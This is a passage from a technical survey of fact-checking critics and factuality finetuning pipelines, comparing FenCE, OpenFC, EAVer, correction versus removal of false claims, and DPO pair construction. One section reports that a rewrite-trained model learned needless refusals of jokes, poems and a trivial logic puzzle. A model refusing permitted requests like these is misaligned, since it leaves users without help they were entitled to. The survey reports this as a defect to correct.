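FenCE's critic gives one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the documents back the whole claim.
- **Contradictory:** the documents conflict with the claim, as with Boseman's birth year.
- **Unverified:** the claim contains information that the documents neither confirm nor refute.

In one example from Xie and colleagues, a summary of a news article about Welsh forestry claimed that conservationists were calling for a national project to protect the forests. The article mentioned conservationists but no such call, so the critique explained what was missing and labeled the claim unverified.

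FenCE counts both contradictory and unverified claims as not factual. The difference still matters for later steps, because a document that contradicts a claim often contains the correct fact, while the generator has nothing to replace an unverified claim with.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth verdict, conflicting evidence, for claims that credible sources both support and contradict when nothing resolves the disagreement. A critic with only three verdicts has to give such a claim one of them, and its choice may depend on which source ranks first.

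### Agentic verification

FenCE follows a fixed procedure for every claim, whereas an agentic critic decides what to search for, which pages to read and when it has enough evidence.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenFC, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, to fact-check claims. They started with 4,361 worked examples. A larger model proposed each step, GPT-5.1 reviewed it before it ran, and only examples whose verdict matched the human one went into training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts, with a small bonus for using few searches. On six fact-checking benchmarks, OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for the untrained model with the same tools and 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with its own web search. Its advantage was largest on the kinds of claims it had trained on, and its accuracy on climate claims was only 47.2%.

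OpenFC makes about nine tool calls per claim, so using it in a training pipeline can take hundreds of thousands of calls. FenCE samples five responses to each of 400 prompts, and Llama 3 8B's biographies average about 35 claims, which makes about 70,000 claims. Checking each of them once with OpenFC would take about 630,000 calls. SAFE can make even more, up to 13 model and search calls per claim.

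*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of fact-checking by checking a whole response at once. Its critic groups claims about the same person or event and assigns a confidence level to each claim. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise, it searches once for the whole group and writes a short note on the evidence, which it can reuse for later claims. The critics are small models finetuned on 1,447 examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

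The table shows their results on the test set of VeriFastScore, a faster variant of VeriScore. Macro-F1 is the average of the critic's F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over this test set and a second one.

| Critic | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | none | 89.2% | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 68.8% | 65.1 |
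| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 63.4 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 63.4 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 70.6 |
| EAVer, trained Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 41.6% | 73.4 |

EAVer runs about three searches per response, so it would need about 6,300 searches for FenCE's 2,000 responses. But it accepted about 40% of the unsupported claims on the first test set and 36% on the second, which humans had labeled.

Its confidence also did not reliably predict whether a verdict was right. The verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues think that medium-confidence claims seem familiar and lead to broad searches. For example, a search on "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the critic can easily confuse the two. Low-confidence claims often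 contain rare names, which lead to more precise searches.

No published work has tested OpenFC or EAVer as the critic in a finetuning pipeline, so it is unknown how much either would improve a generator.

### How Xie and colleagues trained FenCE's critic

The critic starts as Llama 3 8B and is trained on data from eight public datasets in which people judged whether model-written text was factual. The datasets cover summaries, answers to questions, and dialogue. Each example contains a claim, a source document, and a human label.

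These examples have two shortcomings for this purpose. The labels do not explain what is wrong with a claim, so a generator could not use them to correct it. The documents also come mostly from news articles and Wikipedia, whereas the finished critic has to read whatever a search returns. Xie and colleagues address both problems with Llama 3 70B:

1. For each example, the 70B model writes up to ten candidates, each with a critique followed by a label.
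2. If a candidate's label matches the human one, its critique joins the training data. If none matches, they discard the example.
3. The 70B model also writes search queries for the claim, and the three tools described above return new documents.
4. The 70B model judges the claim against the new documents. If its label matches the human label for the original document, the new documents join the training data as well.
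5. They finetune the 8B model to write the critique and then the label, given the claim and the documents.

The label comes after the critique, so a candidate with the right label probably has a sound explanation too. But the matching rule in step 2 is lenient. If the 70B model agreed with the human label on a claim only 20% of the time, ten independent attempts would still have an 89% chance of producing at least one match. The rule therefore mainly removes examples where the 70B model almost always disagrees with the human label. Some of the matching critiques may be rationalizations that reached the right label by luck.

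Most of the human labels also have only two values, factual and non-factual. Xie and colleagues match "supported" to factual, and both "contradictory" and "unverified" to non-factual. For these examples, the critic learns to tell the last two verdicts apart only from the 70B model's judgment.

Step 4 assumes that a claim supported by one document will usually have support elsewhere, and that a made-up claim will not. This can fail when a summary adds a true fact that its source article does not mention, because the human label is "non-factual" but a web search supports the claim. The matching rule should discard the new documents in most such cases.

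After these steps, 77.2% of the training examples had critiques and 54.1% had new documents. Xie and colleagues checked 45 random examples by hand, 15 for each verdict. They found 43 of the critiques (95.6%) and 44 of the sets of new documents (97.8%) accurate. In one of the faulty critiques, the model had labeled an unverified claim contradictory, but the claim would be judged not factual either way. With a sample of 45, the true error rate for critiques could plausibly be as high as 15%. The check also covered only the training data, not the critiques that the finished critic writes.

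### Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact

The main test of the finished critic is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines datasets of claims, documents and human labels. Xie and colleagues report balanced accuracy on ten of these datasets. A critic that accepts every claim scores 50% on this measure, however many of the claims are true.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 66.4% |
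| Llama 3 8B, plain SFT on the human labels | 71.8% |
| With critiques added | 73.7% |
| With critiques and new documents (FenCE) | 74.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 72.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3% |

The small critic was more accurate than the 70B model that wrote its critiques, presumably because checking the critiques against human labels removed many of the larger model's mistakes. This check may also have removed examples whose human labels were wrong. On WiCE, a dataset where more than half of the claims are only partially supported, plain SFT lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 64.6%, while the full method raised it to 76.0%. Xie and colleagues suspect that some of the training datasets label partially supported claims "factual", and that step 2 discards many of these because the 70B model cannot justify the label.

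Later work also supports having the critic write an explanation before its verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter critic to do this, and it scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% without the reasoning. This gap is much larger than the 1.9 points FenCE gained from critiques, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the training recipe. Before this training, prompting the model to reason made it less accurate.

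*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best single model on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, had reached 79.5% by November 2026. The leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, on which most critics do well. Without it, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4%, less than 4 points above FenCE. Hobbs and Hinson work for a company that sells fact-checking, and their own system, which combines three models, scored about the same as nimble-v4-max.

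These scores measure only how well a critic reads a document, because the benchmark supplies the documents. In a pipeline, the search for documents can also fail.

### Choosing a critic

Having the model judge its own responses takes the fewest resources. Self-Eval-SKT, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to evaluate its responses using only what it already knows, without documents, and then uses the scores to build preference pairs. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, Self-Eval-SKT raised Llama 3 8B's factual precision on biographies from 51.0% to 56.8%, while FactTune, which scored responses against retrieved documents, reached 58.5%.

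Self-judging can therefore help, but it cannot catch errors that the model makes consistently. Xie and colleagues also cite *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) for the finding that models judge less accurately because they are biased toward their own output.

A larger prompted model has more knowledge and needs no training, but it misses many errors without documents. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68.8% of unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' test. Some proprietary models' terms of use also restrict training other models on their output, which is one reason Xie and colleagues built an open critic.

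When they have documents to check claims against, large general models and small trained critics now perform about equally well. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists macro-F1 scores on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter critic that learned from a larger model's explanations, scored 86.4. These scores are not comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

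Yang and colleagues' own critic, with 4 billion parameters, scored 84.4 without training on explanations from a state-of-the-art model. They first trained it on explanations written by a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping only those that identified every error human annotators had marked. This is stricter than FenCE's rule, which requires only the right label. They then trained a second model to write false claims that were hard for the critic to detect. When they used a fixed model to write the false claims instead, the critic's score fell from 83.3 to 73.6 in the second round of training.

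Xie and colleagues tested how much a better critic improves the generator, which is what matters for finetuning. They ran three training recipes on Llama 3 8B, first with the untrained generator as the critic and then with FenCE. They measured factual precision on 100 test biographies, where the untrained generator scored 51.0%.

| Training recipe | Generator as critic | FenCE as critic |
|---|---|---|
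| SFT on the best response | 52.52% | 56.26% |
| DPO, preferring corrected responses | 57.18% | 58.91% |
| DPO, preferring higher-scoring responses | 58.45% | 60.89% |

FenCE improved all three recipes. The improvement was largest for SFT, which gained 5.3 points over no training with FenCE's verdicts but only 1.6 with the generator's own. SFT trains on the one response the critic picks, so the model learns directly from a poor choice. DPO learns from many pairs, so some wrong verdicts may cancel out.

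Part of the improvement could come from better evidence. The paper's main text implies that only the FenCE versions used all three search tools, but its appendix states that every method did. If the main text is right, the methods being compared differed in their documents as well as their critic.

### True claims that the critic rejects

A critic can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and the two mistakes affect training differently. An accepted false claim becomes a training target, while a rejected true claim is removed from the response or may be wrongly corrected. The critic's overall accuracy does not show which mistake it makes more often.

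Amatya and colleagues measured both errors for VeriScore. Two of them independently labeled the same 300 claims from six models' responses. VeriScore had accepted half of these claims and rejected the other half. The two labelers saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdicts. They had to rely on this evidence rather than their own knowledge, and they counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence did not settle it. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

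The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labeled, so the task is hard even for people. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, meaning the evidence supported about a third of the rejected claims.

A filter built on these verdicts would keep few false claims but delete many true ones. In the same study, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies with about 28 claims each, of which VeriScore accepted 12 and rejected 16. If the audit's rates held for these claims, the filter would keep less than one unsupported claim per biography and delete five or six supported ones, about a third of the supported claims. This estimate is rough because the rates come from claims on which the annotators agreed. The filter could also delete more true claims than this, because the audit counted a true claim as correctly rejected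 if the search found no evidence for it.

Amatya and colleagues also audited a language model's judgments of whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. Similarly, where the annotators agreed, the model was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A pipeline that deletes irrelevant claims as well as unsupported ones would therefore lose more good text.

Some critics are more likely to accept an unsupported claim than to reject a supported one. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models that each accepted about 89% of supported claims but rejected only about 67% of unsupported ones. Such a critic would keep, on average, 6.2 of the seven true claims in the Wollstonecraft biography and one of the three false ones, raising precision from 70% to 86%.

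VeriScore looks lenient in Zheng and colleagues' test, where it accepted 55.5% of unsupported claims, but the audit's percentages imply that it accepted only about 4 of some 57 unsupported claims there. The two tests used different responses and different sources of correct labels, and probably different language models to run VeriScore. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic's published error pattern will hold for a new generator, and should audit a few hundred claims from that generator's responses.

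Combining critics can shift the balance between rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. When its first two models both found a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of the claims. If an audit shows that a critic rejects too many true claims, a developer can send only the rejected ones to a second critic before changing the response.

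## What to do with a false claim: correct it, remove it or decline to answer

When the critic rejects a claim, a developer can correct it, delete it, replace the whole response with a refusal, or keep the claim and mark it as uncertain. Factual precision is little help in choosing between these options. Correcting or deleting the three false claims in the Wollstonecraft biography raises its score to 1.0, and a refusal isn't counted in the average.

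According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a successful correction preserves information, while a well-placed refusal avoids an unsupported statement. When the edited responses are used as training data, the model also learns to imitate these choices. Corrections may introduce facts the model hasn't learned, which encourages guessing. Deletions make the target responses shorter, and training on refusals can make the model decline questions it could have answered.

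### Correcting every false claim

EVER, by Kang and colleagues, checks each sentence before the model writes the next one, because an early error tends to produce more. (A biography that starts with the wrong profession needs an invented career to match.) For each new sentence, the model goes through five steps:

1. It lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places.
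2. It turns each detail into a yes/no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
3. It answers "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from memory or from search results.
4. If a detail is false, it revises the sentence to match the evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, it rewrites the whole sentence.
5. It checks the new sentence. Details that are still false go through another round, though one round is usually enough. If a detail is still unverifiable, the model adds the warning "not sure" to a long response, or declines to answer a short question.

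Kang and colleagues examined 300 of the "not enough information" verdicts by hand. In 65% of cases, the evidence did not mention the detail. Another 15% needed further inference, 9% were matters of opinion (such as whether the footballer Bobo Baldé had left a lasting impact), and 11% were mistakes by the checker. So the evidence can't be used to correct most unverifiable claims.

How much correction helps depends heavily on the source of the evidence. Llama 2 7B's FActScore on biographies rose from 36.8% to 46.7% when the model checked its sentences from memory, and to 76.9% when it used search results. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked.

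Those scores are for correction at answer time. Kang and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, pairing each corrected biography with uncorrected ones. The trained model scored 52.8% without search. But they trained and tested on the same 183 people, so memorization of the corrected facts may explain much of the gain.

Xie and colleagues repeated the method, using one set of people for training and another for testing. Llama 2 7B's factual precision rose only from 38.6% to 42.7%, compared with 46.6% for FactTune, which doesn't correct false claims. This version also used the generator as its own critic, so the split between training and test people may not explain the whole difference from the original result.

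### FenCE's rule: correct or remove

Xie and colleagues object that correcting every error puts lesser-known facts into the training data. So for each claim that the critic labels contradictory or unverified, they ask the generator "Is this claim factual?" without giving it any documents. If the generator answers "unknown", they have it remove the claim. If it answers "true" or "false", they have it correct the claim using the critic's explanation. The generator then continues the response from the revised passage.

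The method revises at most three false claims in each of a response's first three passages, for a maximum of nine per response. Llama 3 8B's biographies contain about 17 false claims on average, so many revised responses still contain errors.

The rule tests the generator's knowledge only indirectly, because the question is about the false claim and not its replacement. If the generator is asked whether Wollstonecraft married in 1795 and answers "true", it evidently lacks the right year, but the rule still calls for a correction to 1797. The rule also depends on the generator indicating when it lacks knowledge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) notes that models tend to be overconfident even on topics where they have little knowledge, so some lesser-known facts probably get through.

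FenCE's rule also requires a correction when the generator labels an unverified claim "true" or "false", but the critique may contain only a note that the documents don't mention the claim. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the critic's verdict to choose the action, correcting claims that the evidence contradicts and dropping those it can't verify. It works at answer time, so the model doesn't need to know the corrected fact. A training pipeline could combine the two approaches by removing all unverified claims and correcting a contradicted claim only if the generator can recall the right version.

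A correction also depends on how useful the critique is. Xie and colleagues trained their critic to match human labels, which doesn't guarantee that its explanations help with rewriting. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics directly to write critiques that improve revisions. They collected four critiques of each response and five revisions based on each critique, then rewarded each critique by how often a judge model preferred its revisions to the original response. With a critic built on Llama 3 8B, the preference score for revised answers to questions rose from 82.0% to 94.2%, counting ties as half. The judge rated overall quality, so the revisions may not have contained fewer false claims.

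### What the FenCE ablation shows

Xie and colleagues compared their rule with a version that corrects every false claim, using FenCE as the critic for both. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B on 100 test biographies.

| Training data for DPO | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses, ranked by score | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.89% |
| Every false claim corrected | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.37% |
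| False claims corrected or removed | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41% |

Adding corrected responses raised precision by 3.5 points, and removing lesser-known facts instead of correcting them raised it by another 1.0. The model trained with removal also stated slightly more supported claims than the model trained on corrections alone, so removal did not make it less informative.

A one-point gap on 100 prompts could easily be chance. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores for the same person has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. (Random variation alone would give about 12 points if each biography had 31 independent claims.) The standard error of the average difference is then 1.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +4 points. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take more than 800 test prompts, and that still wouldn't account for variation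 between training runs.

Xie and colleagues also report that their rule beat the correct-everything version no matter how many top-ranked responses they used as preferred examples. This is weak support because every comparison used the same 100 test people, and a quirk of that group could favor the rule each time. The main reason to avoid lesser-known facts is still the separate evidence on training with unfamiliar facts.

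Adding revision rounds also had a limited effect. Each extra round raised the precision of the best training responses, but the trained generator's test score stopped rising after the third round. One likely reason is that cleaner examples cannot help a generator recall facts it never learned.

### Keeping only verified claims

Becker and colleagues developed two methods that remove claims and never correct them. The first, Evidence Rewrite, adds a fact-check to FLAME's approach of training on the base model's own responses:

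1. As in FLAME, prompts that don't call for facts keep their human answers.
2. For every other prompt, the base model writes a response and then expands it to about twice the length, to make up for the claims that the filter will remove.
3. The pipeline splits the longer response into claims and checks each one against five passages from Wikipedia.
4. A rewriter, gpt-4o-mini, composes a new response from the supported claims alone. If too few remain for a useful answer, it writes a refusal.

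Evidence Rewrite treats a claim as known if the base model wrote it and Wikipedia supports it, even if the model guessed. For example, if the model gives a different wedding year in every sample and one of them happens to be 1797, the year Wikipedia supports, that claim counts as known.

### Keeping only claims the model can recall

The second method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim in it. It uses no outside documents, and gpt-5-mini does all the work except answering the questions:

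1. It splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and reasoning. These always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that should not give away the answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. gpt-5-mini judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
5. It edits the human answer to remove the claims that fail the test, changing as little else as possible.

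Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim passes if

$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

At least two of the five questions must produce an entailing answer, and at most two may produce a contradicting one. The first condition guards against a question that gives away the answer. The second allows for vague questions with several valid answers.

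Becker and colleagues give examples from Qwen3-4B, with ten answers per claim:

| Claim | Entail | Contradict | Unrelated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe | 0 | 10 | 0 | removed |
| ChatGPT can translate languages | 10 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| Warsaw became the Polish–Lithuanian capital in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | removed |
| The capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | kept |
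| A large language model is trained to process and generate human language | 2 | 0 | 8 | removed |

The dark matter claim is true, but Recall Rewrite removed it because the model answered 27%, dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, all ten times. The method worked as intended, since it is meant to exclude facts that the model can't recall. It also lets a false claim through if a human answer contains an error that the model shares.

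The two Warsaw claims, which contain nearly the same information, show a weakness. Nine of the ten answers about the first claim gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one. For the claim about language models, the judge rejected most answers because they said "language model" without "large".

Such mistakes were fairly common. Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 claims, about a fifth of those it tested. Of the removed claims, 19% had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers entailed them. The rewriter also made mistakes. In one response, it removed every mention of a song's title but kept a question about "the song", and in another it rewrote working code.

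The thresholds are adjustable. Requiring three questions with two entailing answers each cuts the pass rate for tested claims from 79% to 54%. Stricter settings generally produce models that state fewer facts but get more of them right.

### Using the model's confidence instead

UNIT-cut avoids these questions by estimating the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to the words of a claim. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *Balancing Truthfulness* paper discussed above, describes the procedure. GPT-4o splits each human answer into claims, the pipeline scores each claim's uncertainty, and GPT-4o writes a new answer without the most uncertain quarter of the claims.

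This is much cheaper than collecting ten answers per claim, although Recall Rewrite's total bill for 3,468 examples was only $44. But the cutoff always removes a quarter of the claims, so a model that has learned nearly all the facts in the dataset loses as many claims as one that has learned half. Becker and colleagues add that the score is sensitive to a claim's wording and position.

Uncertainty is also a weak predictor of whether a claim is true. Wu and colleagues searched for the uncertainty threshold that best separated true claims from false ones in their trained models' responses. The highest balanced accuracy they found was about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

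### Training refusals

If a response has little left after filtering, a refusal may be a better training target than the remaining fragments. Developers can also create refusals for questions that the model consistently gets wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes such a procedure:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
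4. Have Llama 3 judge how informative the answers are.
5. If the answers are consistently informative and incorrect, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as training data.

The model should be trained to refuse only when it is consistently wrong, because a model that sometimes answers correctly has some knowledge of the fact, and a refusal would train it to withhold that knowledge. Meta's researchers wanted the model to "know what it knows" rather than learn new facts. They also collected a small set of labeled examples on sensitive topics, where the pretraining data often contains contradictions and errors.

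In Recall Rewrite, the rewriter refuses when it decides that too little information remains. It refused 302 of 3,467 examples, often without good reason. In 114 of those cases, the filter had removed no more than a quarter of the tested claims, and in 7 it had removed none. One of the seven was a logic puzzle: if all pizzas are food and I have eaten no food today, have I eaten any pizzas? The human answer was correct and needed no outside facts.

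The trained model learned to repeat these mistakes. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals explain its entire lower score on that test compared with standard SFT. Becker and colleagues suggest not letting the rewriter refuse when the filter has removed nothing.

Refusals on factual prompts were more often justified. The model declined to write 252 of 500 biographies. A model trained on the original human answers attempted 248 of these. In 224 of its attempts, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one attempt was mostly correct. On the more varied WildHalu prompts, however, 8 of the 55 refusals were about subjects that the standard model described well. One was the drug Lovenox, for which all 21 of the standard model's claims were correct.

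The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects how often the model declines to answer. When Becker and colleagues kept the same claim filter but included 100 refusals instead of 302, the model declined only 66 biographies. A developer should therefore set this number rather than leave it to the rewriter.

Refusals can also increase when no training step is designed to add them. After FenCE training, the generator more often declined to write about obscure people but almost never declined to write about famous ones. It also wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones.

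### Marking uncertainty in words

A response can also keep a doubtful claim and warn the reader about it, as EVER does with its "not sure" label. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this with UNIT, a variant of UNIT-cut. They left the human answers intact and ended each with a "reflection" section listing the claims the model was most uncertain about. For the Wollstonecraft biography, that section might include the wedding year.

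The trained models learned to recognize their own uncertainty to some extent, sorting claims into certain and uncertain with a balanced accuracy of about 59–72% in most settings. But the warnings were almost useless for finding errors. Their balanced accuracy in separating true claims from false ones was between 50.5% and 54.7%, where guessing would score 50%.

The answers themselves became neither more nor less truthful, which is unsurprising because the training data still contained all the unfamiliar facts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings may also give users more fact-checking to do. So this approach, in its present form, is a weak substitute for removing false claims.

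### Correction damage

Correction can turn a true claim into a false one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid measured this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), using a system that corrects answers before showing them to the user. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. If the checker rejected any claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, for up to three rounds. Running each of four search setups three times produced 1,920 final answers.

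The researchers audited all 606 claims that the checker rejected in the first round, and a physician confirmed the ones they labeled as hallucinations. Only 284 were hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235. Another 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

After correction, the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 had been correct before they were rewritten, and the other 49 were genuine errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49, or 35%. These 17 are the clearest measure of the damage done by correction, since Masimov and colleagues do not count the 27 as errors in the final answers.

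Correction still helped overall, because only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. It did the most harm when the checker was wrong. The audit counted each rejected claim once and found that the checker had wrongly rejected 75 of the 160. Rewriting turned 15 of those 75 claims into errors and weakened 17 others. The rewriter was told to fix claims that contained no mistake, so it could pass the check only by changing their meaning or making them vaguer.

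These rates come from answers about dense medical guidelines, so they won't be exactly the same for training data. The same mechanism applies, though, because a training pipeline also has a model fix whatever the critic rejects. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, the evidence supported about a third of the rejected claims.

The consequences may be worse in training, because the generator can learn an error in a training target and repeat it, whereas an error introduced at answer time affects only one answer. Rescoring the revised response with the same critic offers little protection. Suppose the critic wrongly rejects 1792 as the publication year of the *Vindication*, and the generator changes it to 1790, which the critic accepts. The revised biography scores higher than the original, so it becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair, and training makes the version with the correct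 year less likely.

Removal is safer when the critic's rejections are unreliable, because wrongly removing a true claim reduces coverage but does not add a falsehood. As a rough estimate from the audit's rates, deleting every rejected claim from one of Llama 3.1 8B's biographies would remove about 10 unsupported claims and 6 supported ones. If correction worked as well as in the cardiology study, where it fixed 38 of 59 distinct hallucinations, it would repair six or seven of the unsupported claims and turn about one supported claim into an error. A small generator would probably be worse at correction than GPT-5.4.

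A developer can reduce the damage from correction by changing only claims that more than one check rejects. In the cardiology study, 56% of the distinct claims rejected under all four search setups were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those rejected under only one. Given the same evidence, a stronger model would not have rejected 45.5% of the claims that correction damaged.

Developers can also miss damage if they look only at precision. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends reporting both the newly supported claims and how much of the original supported content survived. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test the second with 100 claims assumed to be true, each paired with documents that support it and documents that conflict with it. None of the claims needs correcting, so any change to their meaning is damage.

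## How to turn judged responses into training data

After judging and revision, a developer has several responses to each prompt and a verdict on every claim in them. The developer can use the verdicts to select targets for SFT, rank responses into preference pairs for DPO, or label individual responses and sentences as good or bad. The developer can also tag each response with its level of accuracy, so that users can later ask for that level. Some recipes apply one training signal to the whole response, while others treat its true and false sentences differently.

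### Finetuning on the best responses

The simplest method is to finetune the generator on the response with the highest factual precision for each prompt. This needs no rejected responses, but it usually helps less than DPO. With FenCE as the critic, it raised precision only about half as much as DPO on ranked pairs.

Two other experiments found even smaller effects. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) finetuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on selected responses, which raised its precision on long answers only from 77.4% to 77.9%. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), SFT on only the preferred response in each preference pair hardly reduced the share of contradicted claims, while DPO on the full pairs reduced it a great deal. This is probably because SFT doesn't use the rejected responses.

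SFT is still useful as a first stage before DPO. FactTune runs SFT on all the sampled responses, good and bad, so this stage mainly teaches the format. FenCE uses only the top-scoring responses.

### FactTune: every pair of samples

Tian and colleagues sample $n$ responses to each prompt, score them, and compare every response with every other. The one with the higher score becomes the preferred response, and they drop ties. With $m$ prompts and $t$ ties, the number of pairs is

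$$m\binom{n}{2} - t, \qquad \binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten responses per person form 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the biography training set give up to 13,320 pairs. Six responses to each of 900 medical questions give up to 13,500.

The scores can come from checking claims against Wikipedia or from the model's own confidence. The second option uses no documents:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and turns each one into a question. The question has to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could be about a sport, so the better version is "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
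2. A base model answers each question 20 times.
3. The pipeline groups matching answers. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence score for the claim.
4. The response's score is the average over its claims.

As described, this procedure doesn't check whether the most common answer agrees with the claim. If a biography said that Ma plays the flute and the model answered "cello" all 20 times, the false claim would get a perfect score. The method works to the extent that the model answers more consistently about true claims than about false ones. In biographies by Llama 2 7B, training on pairs scored by confidence raised precision from 70.1% to 84.6%, and training on pairs scored against Wikipedia raised it to 89.5%. The two trained models differed more in the number of correct facts they stated per biography. That number was 12.2 before DPO, 11.3 after training on confidence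 scores, and 17.1 after training on Wikipedia scores.

Many pairs of responses have nearly equal scores, and the critic may rank these pairs wrongly. Suppose a critic gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random and two responses contain 30 claims each. If their true precision differs by 5 percentage points, the critic ranks them correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with about 99% if it differs by 30 points. The DPO loss treats both pairs alike. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore keeps a pair only if the gap in precision is large enough to give DPO a meaningful signal.

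The model also learns other traits that tend to accompany accuracy in the pairs. After FactTune training, it wrote simpler and more direct sentences, and some of its biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 1 model as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 questions.

### FenCE: pairs that include revised responses

FenCE revises each of the $N$ sampled responses, which makes $2N$ candidates, and ranks them all by factual precision. Xie and colleagues first run SFT on the top $k$ candidates. For DPO, they take each preferred response from the top $k$ and pair it with every candidate that scored lower. The number of pairs per prompt is

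$$\binom{2N}{2} - \binom{2N-k}{2}$$

The first term counts all pairs among the $2N$ candidates, and the second removes those with neither response in the top $k$. For $N=5$ and $k=3$, this gives $45-21=24$ pairs. 400 training prompts would therefore give up to 9,600 pairs and 1,200 SFT targets.

The limit keeps a mediocre response, such as one with 50% precision, from being preferred to a slightly worse one with 45%. Xie and colleagues found that $k=3$ and $k=5$ worked about equally well, so the exact value seems unimportant.

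Many of the pairs consist of a response and its revision. The text before the first edit is identical in both, so it contributes equally to both log ratios and cancels in the DPO loss. Training then acts only on the text from the first edit onward, which makes these pairs more precise than pairs of independent samples.

EVER always treats the corrected response as the preferred one and the originals as rejected. Xie and colleagues' version makes one corrected response per prompt and pairs it with each of the five original samples, giving five pairs. FenCE also scores the revisions, so a revision that made a response worse can become the rejected one if the critic scores it lower than the original.

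### One prompt through the whole pipeline

The following example is invented, including the person. The prompt is "Tell me a bio of Tilda Maravik." The generator writes five responses, and the second one reads:

> Tilda Maravik (1871–1946) was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen. She studied in Copenhagen and wrote *Mosses of the Western Fjords*, published in 1909. She discovered eleven species of moss and taught at the Bergen Museum.

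The splitter finds ten claims, and the critic judges each one against retrieved documents:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Maravik was born in 1871 | supported |
| Maravik died in 1946 | supported |
| Maravik was Norwegian | supported |
| Maravik was a botanist | supported |
| Maravik came from Bergen | supported |
| Maravik studied in Copenhagen | supported |
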